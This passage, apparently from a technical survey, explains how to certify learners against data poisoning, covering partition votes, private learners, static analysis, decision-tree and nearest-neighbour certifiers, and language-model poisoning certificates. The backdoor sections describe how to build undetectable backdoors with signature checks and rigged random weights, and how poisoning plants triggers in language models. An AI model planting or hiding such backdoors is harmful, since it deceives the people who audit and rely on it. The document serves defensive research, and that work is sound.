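Suppose a private learner with ε = 0.1 assigns an input to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1. After ten changes, the probability of B is at most 0.1 × e, or about 0.27, so A has at least about 0.73 and remains the more likely class. By the same calculation, A stays ahead after 16 changes but might not after 17. With ε = 1, the guarantee covers only one change.

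These probabilities are over the learner's random choices. If a defender trains a single classifier, its chance of an error on this input could rise from 10% to 27% after ten changes. To use the more likely class as a stable prediction, the defender would have to train many times and take a vote, and each run weakens the privacy guarantee.

Strong privacy requires a lot of randomness, which lowers accuracy. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) compared private trees and private logistic regression at two privacy levels, ε = 0.1 and the stricter ε = 0.01. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the stricter level always gave a better robustness guarantee but lower test accuracy. Private learners still fail if the attacker can change enough examples, as the attacks in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) confirmed.

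### Certifying that an answer is correct

The robustly-reliable learners of Balcan and colleagues certify that a prediction is correct, whereas votes certify only that it is stable. The correctness guarantee holds if the true rule belongs to a known class of rules. The true rule disagrees with the training data only on examples the attacker has tampered with. So if every rule in the class that labels an input B makes more mistakes on the training data than the attacker could have caused, the input must belong to A.

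In the small example, with A at 1 to 5 and B at 9 to 13, suppose the true rule is a single cut with A on the left. If an input at 2.5 belonged to B, the cut would lie below 2.5, and the examples at 3, 4 and 5 would all be wrong. The answer A is therefore correct as long as the attacker has corrupted at most two examples. At 7.4, the learner cannot guarantee any answer, even if the data are clean, because cuts at 6 and 8 both fit perfectly but give different answers.

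Finding the best-fitting rule for each possible answer is slow in general, but Balcan and colleagues have an efficient method for linear rules when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution. Neural networks have the problem described in 7.4 for nearly every new input, because some network that fits the training data perfectly would give a different answer.

### Language models and shared features

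Partition voting has recently been applied to language models, which choose their output one token at a time. Each token is chosen by a vote, but changing one token alters the input for all later ones, so a passage is certified only against as much poisoning as its least secure token can withstand. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore also certifies a weaker property, that an attacker can't make the model produce one particular harmful output. Forcing a particular output usually takes far more changed votes than altering the output in any way. If A leads B by 31 votes to 19, changing seven votes can make B win, but an option C with no votes needs 18 changes, because it has to overtake both.

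Their largest test used a model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model. For half the test requests, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples to produce a different valid call, close to the maximum possible with 500 voters. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. On a single graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay.

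Voting may also help against far more poisoning than it can certify against. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data used to teach models which replies people prefer, far more than their 20 voters could certify against. The most successful attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% of the time on the vote.

These certificates cover only the data that the defender divides among the voters. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, which may be one reason they agreed so often. If an attacker had poisoned that model's original training data, every voter would have inherited the fault, and the certificate would not have accounted for it. The same problem affects the label-flipping defences that learn features from the whole set of images, because a single planted image could influence every voter.

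Attackers can already plant backdoors in pretrained feature extractors. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tests a defence against such backdoors together with poisoned data for the final task, but it tests only known attacks and gives no certificate. A vote could protect against poisoned pretraining data only if each voter had its own pretrained model. To withstand the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, a defender would need at least 500 such models, each trained on about 1/500 of the text.

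## Why robustness is hard to read from an algorithm

Levine and Feizi designed the partition vote to come with a certificate, which is a proof of how much poisoning it withstands. Most learners have no such proof, so a defender has to work out their robustness from the code and the training data. This is occasionally easy but usually impractical, for reasons that range from the number of possible training sets to cryptography.

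### Following ranges through a program

Static analysis establishes facts about a program's behaviour without running it on every input. A common method is to follow a range of possible values through each step of the program. In the small example, class A runs from 1 to 5, class B runs from 9 to 13, and the cut is halfway between the class means. If an attacker can add one point to A and the code averages the raw values, the range for the new point is unbounded, so the range for the mean is too. An unclipped average in a learner's code therefore shows that a single bad example may move that average anywhere.

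If the learner first clips every value to between 0 and 14, as in the earlier example, the mean of A must lie between 15/6 (2.5) and 29/6 (about 4.83). That puts the cut between 6.75 and 7.92. This short calculation covers infinitely many training sets, because it shows that the learner still classifies all ten clean points correctly wherever the attacker puts the new point.

Tracking each mean as a separate range loses information, though. Suppose the attacker may add the point to either class. The mean of A still lies between 2.5 and 4.83, and the mean of B now lies between 9.17 and 11.5. Combining the extremes gives a cut anywhere from 5.83 to 8.17. But the attacker has only one point and can't move both means, so the cut actually stays between 6.08 and 7.92. An input at 8 is therefore always assigned to B, but the analysis can't confirm this because 8 is below 8.17. Such an analysis is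 sound, because it never counts a non-robust case as robust, but it is not complete, because it misses some robust cases.

*Static Analysis for Machine Learning* (Urban, 2024) gives a similar example for a small trained neural network whose two inputs lie between 0 and 1. With simple ranges, one class scores between 0 and 10 and the other between −4 and 4. These ranges overlap, so either class might win. Tracking how each intermediate number depends on the original inputs narrows the ranges to 2 to 8 and −1 to 1, which proves that the first class always wins. Training a network is much harder to analyse than using one, because training repeats steps like these a vast number of times and the ranges tend to widen along the way.

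### The same code on different data

The proof for the clipped mean depended on the ten training values as well as the code. Like the proof for the median rule, it fails if class B lies at 6 to 10 instead, because a planted A at 14 then moves the cut to 6.42, above the lowest B value.

Real datasets differ even more. Gupta and colleagues used a tool called RobustRange to estimate how many training labels an attacker would have to flip so that some linear rule fits all the labels and misclassifies a chosen test input. For telling handwritten 0s from 4s, about 11 of 1,404 labels were enough on average, and two were enough for one particular 0. For a set of loan applications, the average was 3,548 of 11,200. These figures are upper bounds. They also include labels that no linear rule would have fitted anyway, so part of the gap between the datasets reflects how messy the loan data are.

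Robustness is also a claim about many training runs. A single run can disprove the claim that a program never divides by zero. Disproving the claim that removing ten training examples never changes a prediction takes two runs, one on the actual data and one on an altered set that gives a different answer. For one prediction, comparing the answers is easy. The defender trains once on the actual data, notes the answer, and checks whether an altered set gives the same one. The difficulty is doing this for every permitted alteration.

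### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 that applies to any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. Robustness to poisoning is a property of this kind.

No procedure can judge the robustness of every learning algorithm. Suppose a learner is given n training examples and runs an arbitrary program P for n steps. If P has stopped by then, the learner classifies by class means, and otherwise it assigns everything to class B. This learner always finishes. If P never stops, the learner returns the same classifier whatever the data, so poisoning can't affect it. If P stops after a million steps, one extreme point can ruin the classifier on any training set above that size. A procedure that could judge every learner's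 robustness could therefore determine whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The theorem doesn't rule out an analysis that sometimes answers "don't know". It also doesn't apply to a fixed, finite training run. A defender with 1,000 particular examples could in principle train on every permitted dataset and compare the answers, provided the learner is certain to finish and the list of permitted corruptions is finite. For the contrived learner, the defender could run P for 1,000 steps to see which of the two rules applies.

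What stops the defender is the cost. The number of ways to choose 10 of the 1,000 examples to remove is

1000! / (10! · 990!) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³

Trying them all would take about eight billion years at a million training runs a second. Planted examples allow even more possibilities, since a single 28-by-28 image with 256 possible shades per pixel can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

A question about a huge number of datasets can still be easy to answer. Suppose the learner uses the median rule on single numbers, and the two classes lie well apart. To push the cut as far up as possible, an attacker removes the lowest values and only has to choose how to split the ten removals between the classes. That gives 11 datasets to try, and pushing the cut down gives another 11. Training on these 22 datasets gives the same answer as training on all 2.6 × 10²³.

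### Fewest label flips for a linear rule

Linear classifiers with many features have no known shortcut of this kind. Gupta and colleagues proved that finding the fewest label flips that change one prediction is NP-complete. They showed that a fast way to solve this problem would also give a fast way to solve vertex cover, a well-known problem.

In the puzzle, some points in a set are joined by lines, and the aim is to select as few points as possible so that every line has at least one selected end. A triangle needs two points, because selecting only one corner leaves the opposite side uncovered. Large networks can be far harder to solve, and no known method is both fast and always right.

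Gupta and colleagues turn the triangle into a training set with one yes-or-no feature for each corner and a fourth feature that marks sides. Each corner becomes an example labeled B, and each side becomes an example labeled A. A linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, and a positive score means A. The table gives the scores under two sets of weights.

| Example | Features | Clean label | Score with weights (−1, −1, −1, 3) | Score with weights (3, 3, −1, −1) |
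|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | B | −1 | 3 |
| Corner 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | B | −1 | 3 |
| Corner 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | −1 | −1 |
| Side 1–2 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | A | 1 | 5 |
| Side 2–3 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | A | 1 | 1 |
| Side 1–3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | A | 1 | 1 |
| Test input | (0, 0, 0, 1) | – | 3 | −1 |

The weights (−1, −1, −1, 3) fit all six clean labels and put the test input in A. The attacker wants it in B, which requires a negative fourth weight. The score of side 1–2 is the sum of the first, second and fourth weights. If that side is still labeled A, the sum must be positive, so the first or second weight must be positive. A corner with a positive weight gets a positive score, so the attacker must have changed that corner's label from B to A.

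The same reasoning applies to every side, so the attacker must flip either the side's own label or the label of a corner at one of its ends. Flipping a corner is at least as good, because it also takes one flip and may deal with other sides as well. The minimum number of flips is therefore the smallest number of corners that together touch every side, which is two. Flipping corners 1 and 2 is enough, as the weights (3, 3, −1, −1) show.

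This argument works for rules without a constant term. Gupta and colleagues also allow the rule to add a constant b, and then the attacker doesn't need to flip any labels in the triangle, because four weights of 9 with b = −10 fit every clean label and put the test input in B. The proof is easy to repair by adding four examples with all features zero and the label A. Then b can't be negative unless the attacker flips all four, which takes more flips than flipping two corners. When b is zero or above, the rest of the argument still holds.

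The construction works for any network of points and lines, so a fast method for counting flips would also solve vertex cover quickly. A proposed answer is easy to check by counting how many training labels a given rule gets wrong. Problems with both features are called NP-complete, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains that there are tens of thousands of them, all equivalent. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

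It is also not known exactly how slow the best method must be. Many computer scientists used to believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that these problems take exponential time in the worst case, but OpenAI refuted it in 2026. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts that the algorithm behind the refutation will never beat the solvers people already use in practice.

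NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and a particular dataset may be much easier. The difficulty depends heavily on the number of features. With a single feature, there are only n + 1 places to put a cut among n training values, so a computer can try them all, whereas the proof needs a separate feature for every corner. The proof also covers any linear rule that fits the flipped labels, regardless of which learner finds it, but a defender who knows the learner may be able to use its structure, as is possible with the median rule.

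### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

So far the defender has known both the learning algorithm and the data. Someone who buys a trained classifier may have only the classifier itself, which can be much less informative than it looks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company also runs a side business telling applicants which digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier approves the loan.

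One way to build this backdoor uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The company adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If certain digits of an application are a valid signature of the rest, the check overrides the classifier and approves the loan. An auditor could try billions of applications without finding a valid signature. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that the usual training steps no longer change it.

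An auditor who reads the code would see the signature check, even if they couldn't trigger it. Another backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor who has the training data and every weight. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a layer of cosines with random weights and then trains a linear classifier on the results. The company runs this method faithfully on the correct data, except that it rigs the random draw of the weights so that adding a secret vector to any input shifts the argument of each cosine by about π. Since cos(t + π) = −cos t, every feature changes sign, and so does the classification.

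Distinguishing these weights from weights without a backdoor would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard and have used to design encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits extra algebraic structure in certain lattices, and Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without it. The backdoor relies on lattices without this structure.

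Undetectable backdoors also limit what a verifier can do. Suppose honest training would produce a classifier with no adversarial examples. The backdoored version has one close to every input, so a sound verifier must reject it. If the verifier is also efficient, it can't distinguish the two classifiers, so it must almost always reject the honest one too.

The white-box construction has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the company alters it can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that outsiders can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong without the secret, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage. Their own construction does give the owner an advantage, and it works for a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed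 random matrix. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one. This backdoor plants a different flaw, which lets the owner make large changes to an input that hardly affect the network's output.

### How much of this a poisoner can do

These attackers control the training process, while a poisoner controls only some of the data, which makes a large difference for backdoors. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who teaches a network a secret trigger rule only through labelled examples. Training on those examples produces a network that recognises the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs could recover the rule by running the same process. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

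Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, both the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved with more examples. When the trigger depended on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The defender still needs examples that contain the trigger, and someone who doesn't suspect a backdoor is unlikely to have any. Kaneko's result covers reconstructing a trigger rule but doesn't guarantee that a defender will notice the backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who hide information in carefully optimised inputs as well as in the labels.

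For a defender who trains the classifier in-house, the cryptographic results are mainly a warning about outside help. In the cosine construction, the company tampered only with the random weights, so checking that the right code ran on the right data would not have exposed the tampering. The bank would also have had to supply the random numbers itself or get them from several independent sources that were unlikely to collude.

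### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to know whether a backdoor exists. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare such a defense to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their methods rely on an easy check that the suspect model is accurate on most inputs. An attacker who wants to keep that accuracy can corrupt the model's behavior on only a small share of inputs.

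Suppose the correct output for an input x between 0 and 100 is 2x + 1, and a backdoored model returns it everywhere except between 49 and 51, where it returns 0. The defender needs the correct output at 50. Averaging the model's outputs at nearby inputs, as randomised smoothing does, gives 0 if those inputs all lie between 49 and 51. The defender instead queries the model at two random inputs, say 20 and 30. The model returns 41 and 61, and a straight line through these points gives the correct value of 101 at 50. Some pairs will include a corrupted input, so the defender repeats this with many pairs and takes the median of the results.

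For an input with n features, the defender picks two other inputs on a line through it. This needs no new labelled data, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes on the order of n examples. However, the method multiplies any small errors in the model's ordinary outputs by about n. The guarantee also requires the correct outputs to be close to a linear function and the inputs to be evenly spread over a suitable region.

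Goldwasser and colleagues have related methods for outputs close to a polynomial and for some yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. None of these methods applies to photographs or ordinary text, where nobody knows a simple formula for the correct label.

Such methods could extend only so far. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses a game in which an attacker changes a function at a randomly chosen trigger input while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. Any efficiently learnable class of functions also has an efficient defence. For decision trees of moderate size, defence is strictly easier than learning. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits, which can represent any efficient computation of a given size.

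### Choosing a learner that is easy to prove robust

These difficulties can make proofs of robustness seem out of reach, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015) records a similar pessimism about formal verification in general. Steinhardt, who later worked on the bounds for poisoned data described earlier, said that computer scientists could verify only specific, low-level requirements, such as that a number stays within a set range. In Steinhardt's view, researchers lacked the mathematical tools even to state complicated requirements about the real world.

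Finding proofs has since become much easier. In 2022, Fortnow still thought it a distant dream that an AI system could fill in the details of a research paper's proofs. He now writes in Computational Complexity that AI models find the proofs themselves. But a better prover can't prove that a fragile learner is robust. It also can't decide what to prove, which was Steinhardt's main concern. The owner of a spam filter still has to decide whether attackers are likely to add messages, change labels or do both.

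Low-level requirements can be enough if the designer picks the right learner, and this is the best reply to the pessimists. The proof for the clipped mean needed only that each value stay between 0 and 14, the kind of requirement that Steinhardt called verifiable in 2015. A partition vote requires that each example reach only one classifier and that training be repeatable. A programmer can check both conditions in the code without understanding how a neural network arrives at its vote.

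Rice's theorem covers all programs and the NP-completeness result covers all datasets, but a designer has to prove something about only one program, and can choose which one. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, but a loop that counts to ten obviously does. The cryptographic results are harder to design around. A dishonest trainer could plant the same backdoor in every classifier in a partition vote, so the vote's certificate assumes that the defender controls the training.

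A simple proof may also guarantee much less robustness than the learner has. The basic certificate for a partition vote understates robustness in this way, and finding the smallest attack that would succeed would again require searching through the possible training sets.

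## Programs that prove robustness for particular learners

Several research groups have written programs that each try to prove one kind of learner robust, given a training set and a corruption budget. Most of these programs train once on a description that covers every dataset the budget permits, which avoids training on each dataset separately. A loose description is quick to compute with, but the program often can't determine whether the learner is robust.

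### Computing with sets

Tracking ranges through a program is one form of abstract interpretation, a general method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analysis replaces each value with a description of every value possible at that point, such as "between 2.5 and 4.83", and each operation with a version that works on descriptions. For the analysis to be sound, each description must cover every result the real program could produce, but it may also cover results that can't occur.

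The analysis ends with a description that covers every classifier training could produce, but may also include some that no permitted dataset would produce. If all the classifiers in the description give an input the same label, no corruption within the budget can change that label. If they disagree, there may be a real attack, or the extra classifiers may have caused a false alarm, and the analysis doesn't show which. More detailed descriptions cause fewer false alarms but take longer to compute with.

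### One split of a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, such as whether a number is at most 10. It then returns the most common label among the training examples with the same results. The learner chooses the tests one at a time, picking whichever best separates the classes at each step.

In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) applied abstract interpretation to decision-tree learning in a program called Antidote, which is unrelated to the network detector of the same name. They assume that an attacker may have added up to n examples, so the clean dataset is the training set with up to n examples removed.

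Their running example has 13 numbers. Seven are white (1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10) and six are black (0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14). The best split separates the numbers that are at most 10 from the rest. Nine numbers are at most 10, and seven of those are white, so the tree labels an input of 5 white. If the attacker added up to two examples, there are 78 + 13 + 1 = 92 possible clean datasets.

Antidote represents all 92 possible training sets with one pair, made up of the 13 examples and the maximum number that may need to be removed, 2. After the split at 10, the pair contains the nine lower examples and the number 2, because both planted examples might be among those nine. Antidote ignores the other branch because an input of 5 never reaches it.

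Next, Antidote computes a range for each class's share of the group. At least five whites remain, out of at most nine examples, so the white share is at least 5/9. The black share is at most 2/7, so white wins in every case. The true minimum for white is 5/7, because removing two whites also shrinks the group to seven. Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and denominator separately, so it includes the impossible share of 5/9, but this doesn't change the result here.

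The imprecision of interval arithmetic does more harm when Antidote has to work out which question the learner would choose. The learner chooses the question with the lowest score. A group of m examples with a share p of whites adds 2mp(1 − p) to the score, which is zero if the group has only one colour. Across the 92 datasets, the split at 10 never scores above 3.1 and a split at 4 never scores below 4, so the learner never chooses the split at 4. But interval arithmetic gives ranges of about 0 to 8.6 for the split at 10 and 1 to 15.3 for the split at 4. Because these overlap, Antidote must allow for both splits. A split at 4 would put the input 5 in a group of four whites and four blacks, where either colour could end up in the majority. These rules therefore can't confirm that 5 stays white, although it does in all 92 datasets.

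When several questions remain possible, Antidote can merge the resulting groups into one pair or follow each group separately. Merging can lose a great deal of information. A later version of *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* describes a case with nine training examples, one of which may be planted. Two possible questions put the input in different groups of five that share one example. A single pair covering both groups must contain all nine examples and allow for five removals. Following the groups separately avoids this loss, but the number of groups can grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

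### What Antidote proved

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on data about iris flowers, two sets of breast tumour records, and images of handwritten 1s and 7s in greyscale and in black and white. The decision trees were one to four levels deep. For each test input, the team doubled the number of poisoned training examples allowed until the proof failed.

For decision trees limited to two questions, Antidote proved that 38 of 100 greyscale test digits would keep their predicted labels even if an attacker had planted 64 of the 13,007 training examples. Each proof covers about 10¹⁷⁴ datasets and took about 800 seconds on average. Antidote also proved, in 90 seconds, that one digit would still be classified as a 7 with up to 192 planted examples, or 1.5% of the training set.

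A proof attempt failed if the ranges were inconclusive, the program ran out of memory, or an hour passed. Deeper trees and larger budgets made failure more likely. The other 62 digits may or may not be robust, because Antidote doesn't search for attacks.

### Nearest neighbours, with counterexamples

*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) presents a program that can also prove a prediction is not robust. The program analyses the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the most common label among its K closest training examples. Standard software chooses K by cross-validation, which tests each candidate K on each part of the training data in turn, using the rest as neighbours. A planted example can therefore change a prediction by being close to the input, or from far away by changing the choice of K.

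The program begins with a quick check. In the small example (A at 1 to 5, B at 9 to 13), suppose the input is at 2 and an attacker planted up to three of the ten examples. With K = 3, the three nearest neighbours in the clean data must be among the six nearest examples in the full data, which are five A's and one B. In the worst case, all three planted examples are A's, and removing them leaves two A's and one B, so the label is still A. The same check with K = 1 also gives A. If 1 and 3 are the only candidates for K, the program can certify the prediction without retraining.

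If K may also be 5, the quick check fails because the eight nearest examples are five A's and three B's, and removing three A's leaves B in the majority. This would change the prediction only if cross-validation on the remaining seven examples chose K = 5. Of the 175 ways to remove up to three examples, only the 56 that remove three of the eight nearest could change the label, so the program skips the rest. For each of the 56, it repeats the cross-validation, recalculating only the results that the removal could affect.

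If the search finds a set of examples whose removal changes the label, the program returns that set as a counterexample. This shows that the prediction depends on those examples, not that anyone planted them. If the search finishes without finding a counterexample, the prediction is robust. If it runs out of time, the program returns "unknown".

The table gives the results for six datasets. The last column is for the team's earlier program, which could only certify.

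| Dataset | Training examples | Budget | Proved robust | Proved not robust | Unknown | Unknown with earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 135 | 3 | 87% | 7% | 7% | 27% |
| Small digit images | 1,617 | 16 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 19% |
| Phone sensor data | 9,784 | 97 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 28% |
| Letters | 18,999 | 190 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 94% |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 180 | 75% | 23% | 2% | 25% |
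| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 150 | 36% | 64% | 0% | 64% |

The new program certifies hardly any more predictions than the old one on the larger datasets. Nearly all the predictions that the old program left undecided there turned out not to be robust, so it had raised few false alarms, but its users couldn't know that. The new program takes longer to provide this extra information, averaging from 4 seconds per input for the letters to 558 seconds for the photographs, compared with about a second for the old one. It is still far faster than trying every dataset. For iris flowers with a budget of two, trying every dataset took 3,086 seconds per input and the new program took 5, with the same answers for all 15 test flowers.

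Li and colleagues also criticise another group's earlier method for treating K as fixed. The method does not account for the effect of planted examples on the choice of K, so it can certify a prediction that is not robust for the learner people use in practice.

### Following a parameter through training

Neural networks are harder to analyse because training repeats a calculation thousands of times, and errors in the analysis accumulate. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks a range of possible values for every parameter through gradient descent. Each step of gradient descent averages the gradients of a batch of examples, multiplies the average by a small learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

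For example, a learner might have one parameter that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.1, and a batch of four examples that each have a gradient of 1. The attacker can replace one example with anything. The replacement's gradient could be any size, so the learner has to clip gradients, here to between −1 and 1. The average gradient is then between (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and (3 + 1)/4 = 1, so after the step the parameter is between −0.1 and −0.05.

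In the next step, the clean gradients are also uncertain because they depend on the parameter. If each equals the parameter plus 1, they lie between 0.9 and 0.95. If the attacker can replace one example in this batch too, the average gradient is between 0.425 and 0.9625. Subtracting a tenth of it from the parameter gives a new value between −0.19625 and −0.0925.

This range is too wide. Its lower end combines a parameter of −0.1 with clean gradients of 0.95, which occur only when the parameter is −0.05. The parameter can only be between −0.1925 and −0.09625. The error is small, but it grows with every step. After ten steps, the calculated range is 0.71 wide, while the real one is 0.36. The real range never gets wider than 0.67, because the clean gradients keep pulling the parameter back, but the calculated range keeps growing.

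A network with many parameters adds another source of error. The method finds the worst examples to replace for each parameter separately, but a real attacker has to choose one set of replacements for all of them.

After training, the method runs a test input through the network with these ranges instead of exact parameters. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the method certifies the prediction.

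### Speed against precision

Analysing the ranges usually adds less than twice the normal training time, but more precise descriptions take much longer. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a support vector machine with ten parameters on 128 points in two interlocking half-moons, and allowed the attacker to flip one label. Simple ranges had a total width of 339.7 and took 2.2 seconds to compute. An exact formulation of the whole training process reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. The problem was small enough for the team to also train with each of the 128 labels flipped in turn, which confirmed that the exact ranges were as narrow as possible.

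Computing simple ranges for handwritten digits with flipped labels took a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours for a partition vote among 3,000 classifiers, but the partition vote certified more predictions at every budget tested. The team had to reduce each image to 32 numbers to get useful ranges, because the method's ranges are especially loose when there are more than two classes.

The method does better when the attacker can reach only a small part of each batch and training changes only a small part of the network. In a medical test, the team retrained the last layer of a network that separated normal from abnormal retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch showed a condition the network had not seen before. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until the attacker could mislabel about 600 of those 3,000 scans. This guarantee doesn't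 cover the data used to train the original network. Backdoors were much harder to rule out, because the attacker can also alter the scan at test time. The guaranteed accuracy on altered scans fell below 50% when pixel values could change by 0.009, even with no poisoning.

More parameters and more training steps weaken the guarantees, while larger batches strengthen them because the same number of bad examples then makes up a smaller share of each batch. This suggests the method suits retraining a small part of an existing network better than training a large network from scratch.

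### Bounding the number of label flips

RobustRange, the label-flipping tool from Gupta and colleagues, computes lower and upper bounds on the fewest label flips needed for some linear rule to fit every label and give a test input the attacker's chosen class. It computes these bounds without following the training process.

To find an upper bound on the number of label flips needed to change a prediction, the program adds many copies of the test input to the training set, all with the attacker's label, and trains a linear classifier. If the classifier gives the test input that label, flipping the label of every original training example it misclassifies would be enough to change the prediction.

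For the lower bound, RobustRange divides the training set into small parts and uses mixed-integer programming to find the exact minimum for each part. Mixed-integer programming solves optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 1 for each flipped label and a 0 for the rest. Any rule that suits the attacker must disagree with at least the minimum number of labels in each part, so the sum of these minimums is a lower bound for the whole set.

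Gupta and colleagues ran RobustRange on 15 datasets, seven of which are in the table. They also flipped the labels behind the upper bound and retrained the classifier. The last column shows how often it then gave the attacker's label.

| Dataset | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Attack worked after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 4s | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
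| Letters D and O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 55% |
| Student essays (BERT features) | 11,678 | 0 | 351 | 22% |
| Pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 98% |
| Census incomes | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Tweets (word counts) | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 | 100% |

The bounds are usually far apart. The average lower bound is below 1 on 11 of the 15 datasets, partly because a linear rule can often fit a small part of the data whatever the attacker wants. Results for some individual inputs are much stronger. In the census data, the median lower bound is zero, but it is above 500 for 5% of test inputs.

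The upper bounds come with sets of labels to flip. For example, an attacker could relabel two training 0s as 4s to make the learner classify one handwritten 0 as a 4. But the tool only shows that some linear rule would fit the new labels and classify this digit as a 4. The learner may choose another rule, which is why the attacks on digits worked only 17% of the time.

The lower bound similarly guarantees only that, with fewer flips, no linear rule can fit every label and also give the attacker's class. A learner that accepts a few training errors might still return a rule that gives that class. The bound is therefore not a certificate for logistic regression or a support vector machine when no linear rule fits every label even before any labels are flipped.

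Gupta and colleagues also tested whether cleaning the data first would help, using an existing method that corrects labels that disagree with those of nearby examples. Cleaning could in principle raise the average upper and lower bounds, since they depend on the dataset, but it increased average robustness on only two of the 15 datasets and reduced it on the rest.

### Exact answers for small models

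Mixed-integer programming can also describe a particular training run exactly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) combines the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test predictions in a single optimisation problem. The solver searches for the changes that do the most damage.

The solver tracks the damage from the worst attack found so far and a proven upper limit on the damage from any attack. It divides the problem into cases and discards those that can't contain a worse attack than the one it has found, gradually narrowing the gap between the two figures. When they are equal, the solver has proved that no attack does more damage than the one it found. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid guarantee, though it may be too pessimistic.

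The experiments used only linear models and gave the solver an hour per problem.

| Dataset | Training examples | Task | Attacker's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | Separate two kinds of flower | Replace 8 examples with anything in a set range |
| Halfmoons | 100 | Separate two curved groups of points | Flip various numbers of labels |
| Diabetes | 320 | Predict how far the disease has progressed | Change 50 target values by up to 0.5 each |

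On Halfmoons, the solver proved that it had found the worst attack only for budgets below six flips. Flipping up to five of 100 labels gives about 79 million possible datasets. For label flips, the exact method doesn't get much further than trying every dataset, which the team can do for budgets of up to about four flips by retraining many models at once. Its advantage is clearer when the attacker can change values continuously, as in the other two experiments, because then there is no finite list of datasets to try.

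On the Diabetes dataset, the worst attack kept the training loss oscillating. An exact solution can therefore show how a strong attack works, as well as how much damage it does.

Incomplete methods such as Abstract Gradient Training could guarantee only 0% accuracy in all these experiments. With so few training examples, each bad one makes up a large part of its batch, and the ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. The exact method avoids this by tracking how the parameters depend on one another and on the attacker's choices. Even when it runs out of time, its guarantee is at least as strong as those of the incomplete methods, because it starts from their ranges.

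### One random seed at a time

Abstract Gradient Training and the exact method both assume that the learner starts from the same parameters and processes the examples in the same order, with or without poisoning. Each certificate therefore covers only one random seed, and retraining with a new seed requires a new certificate even if the data hasn't changed.

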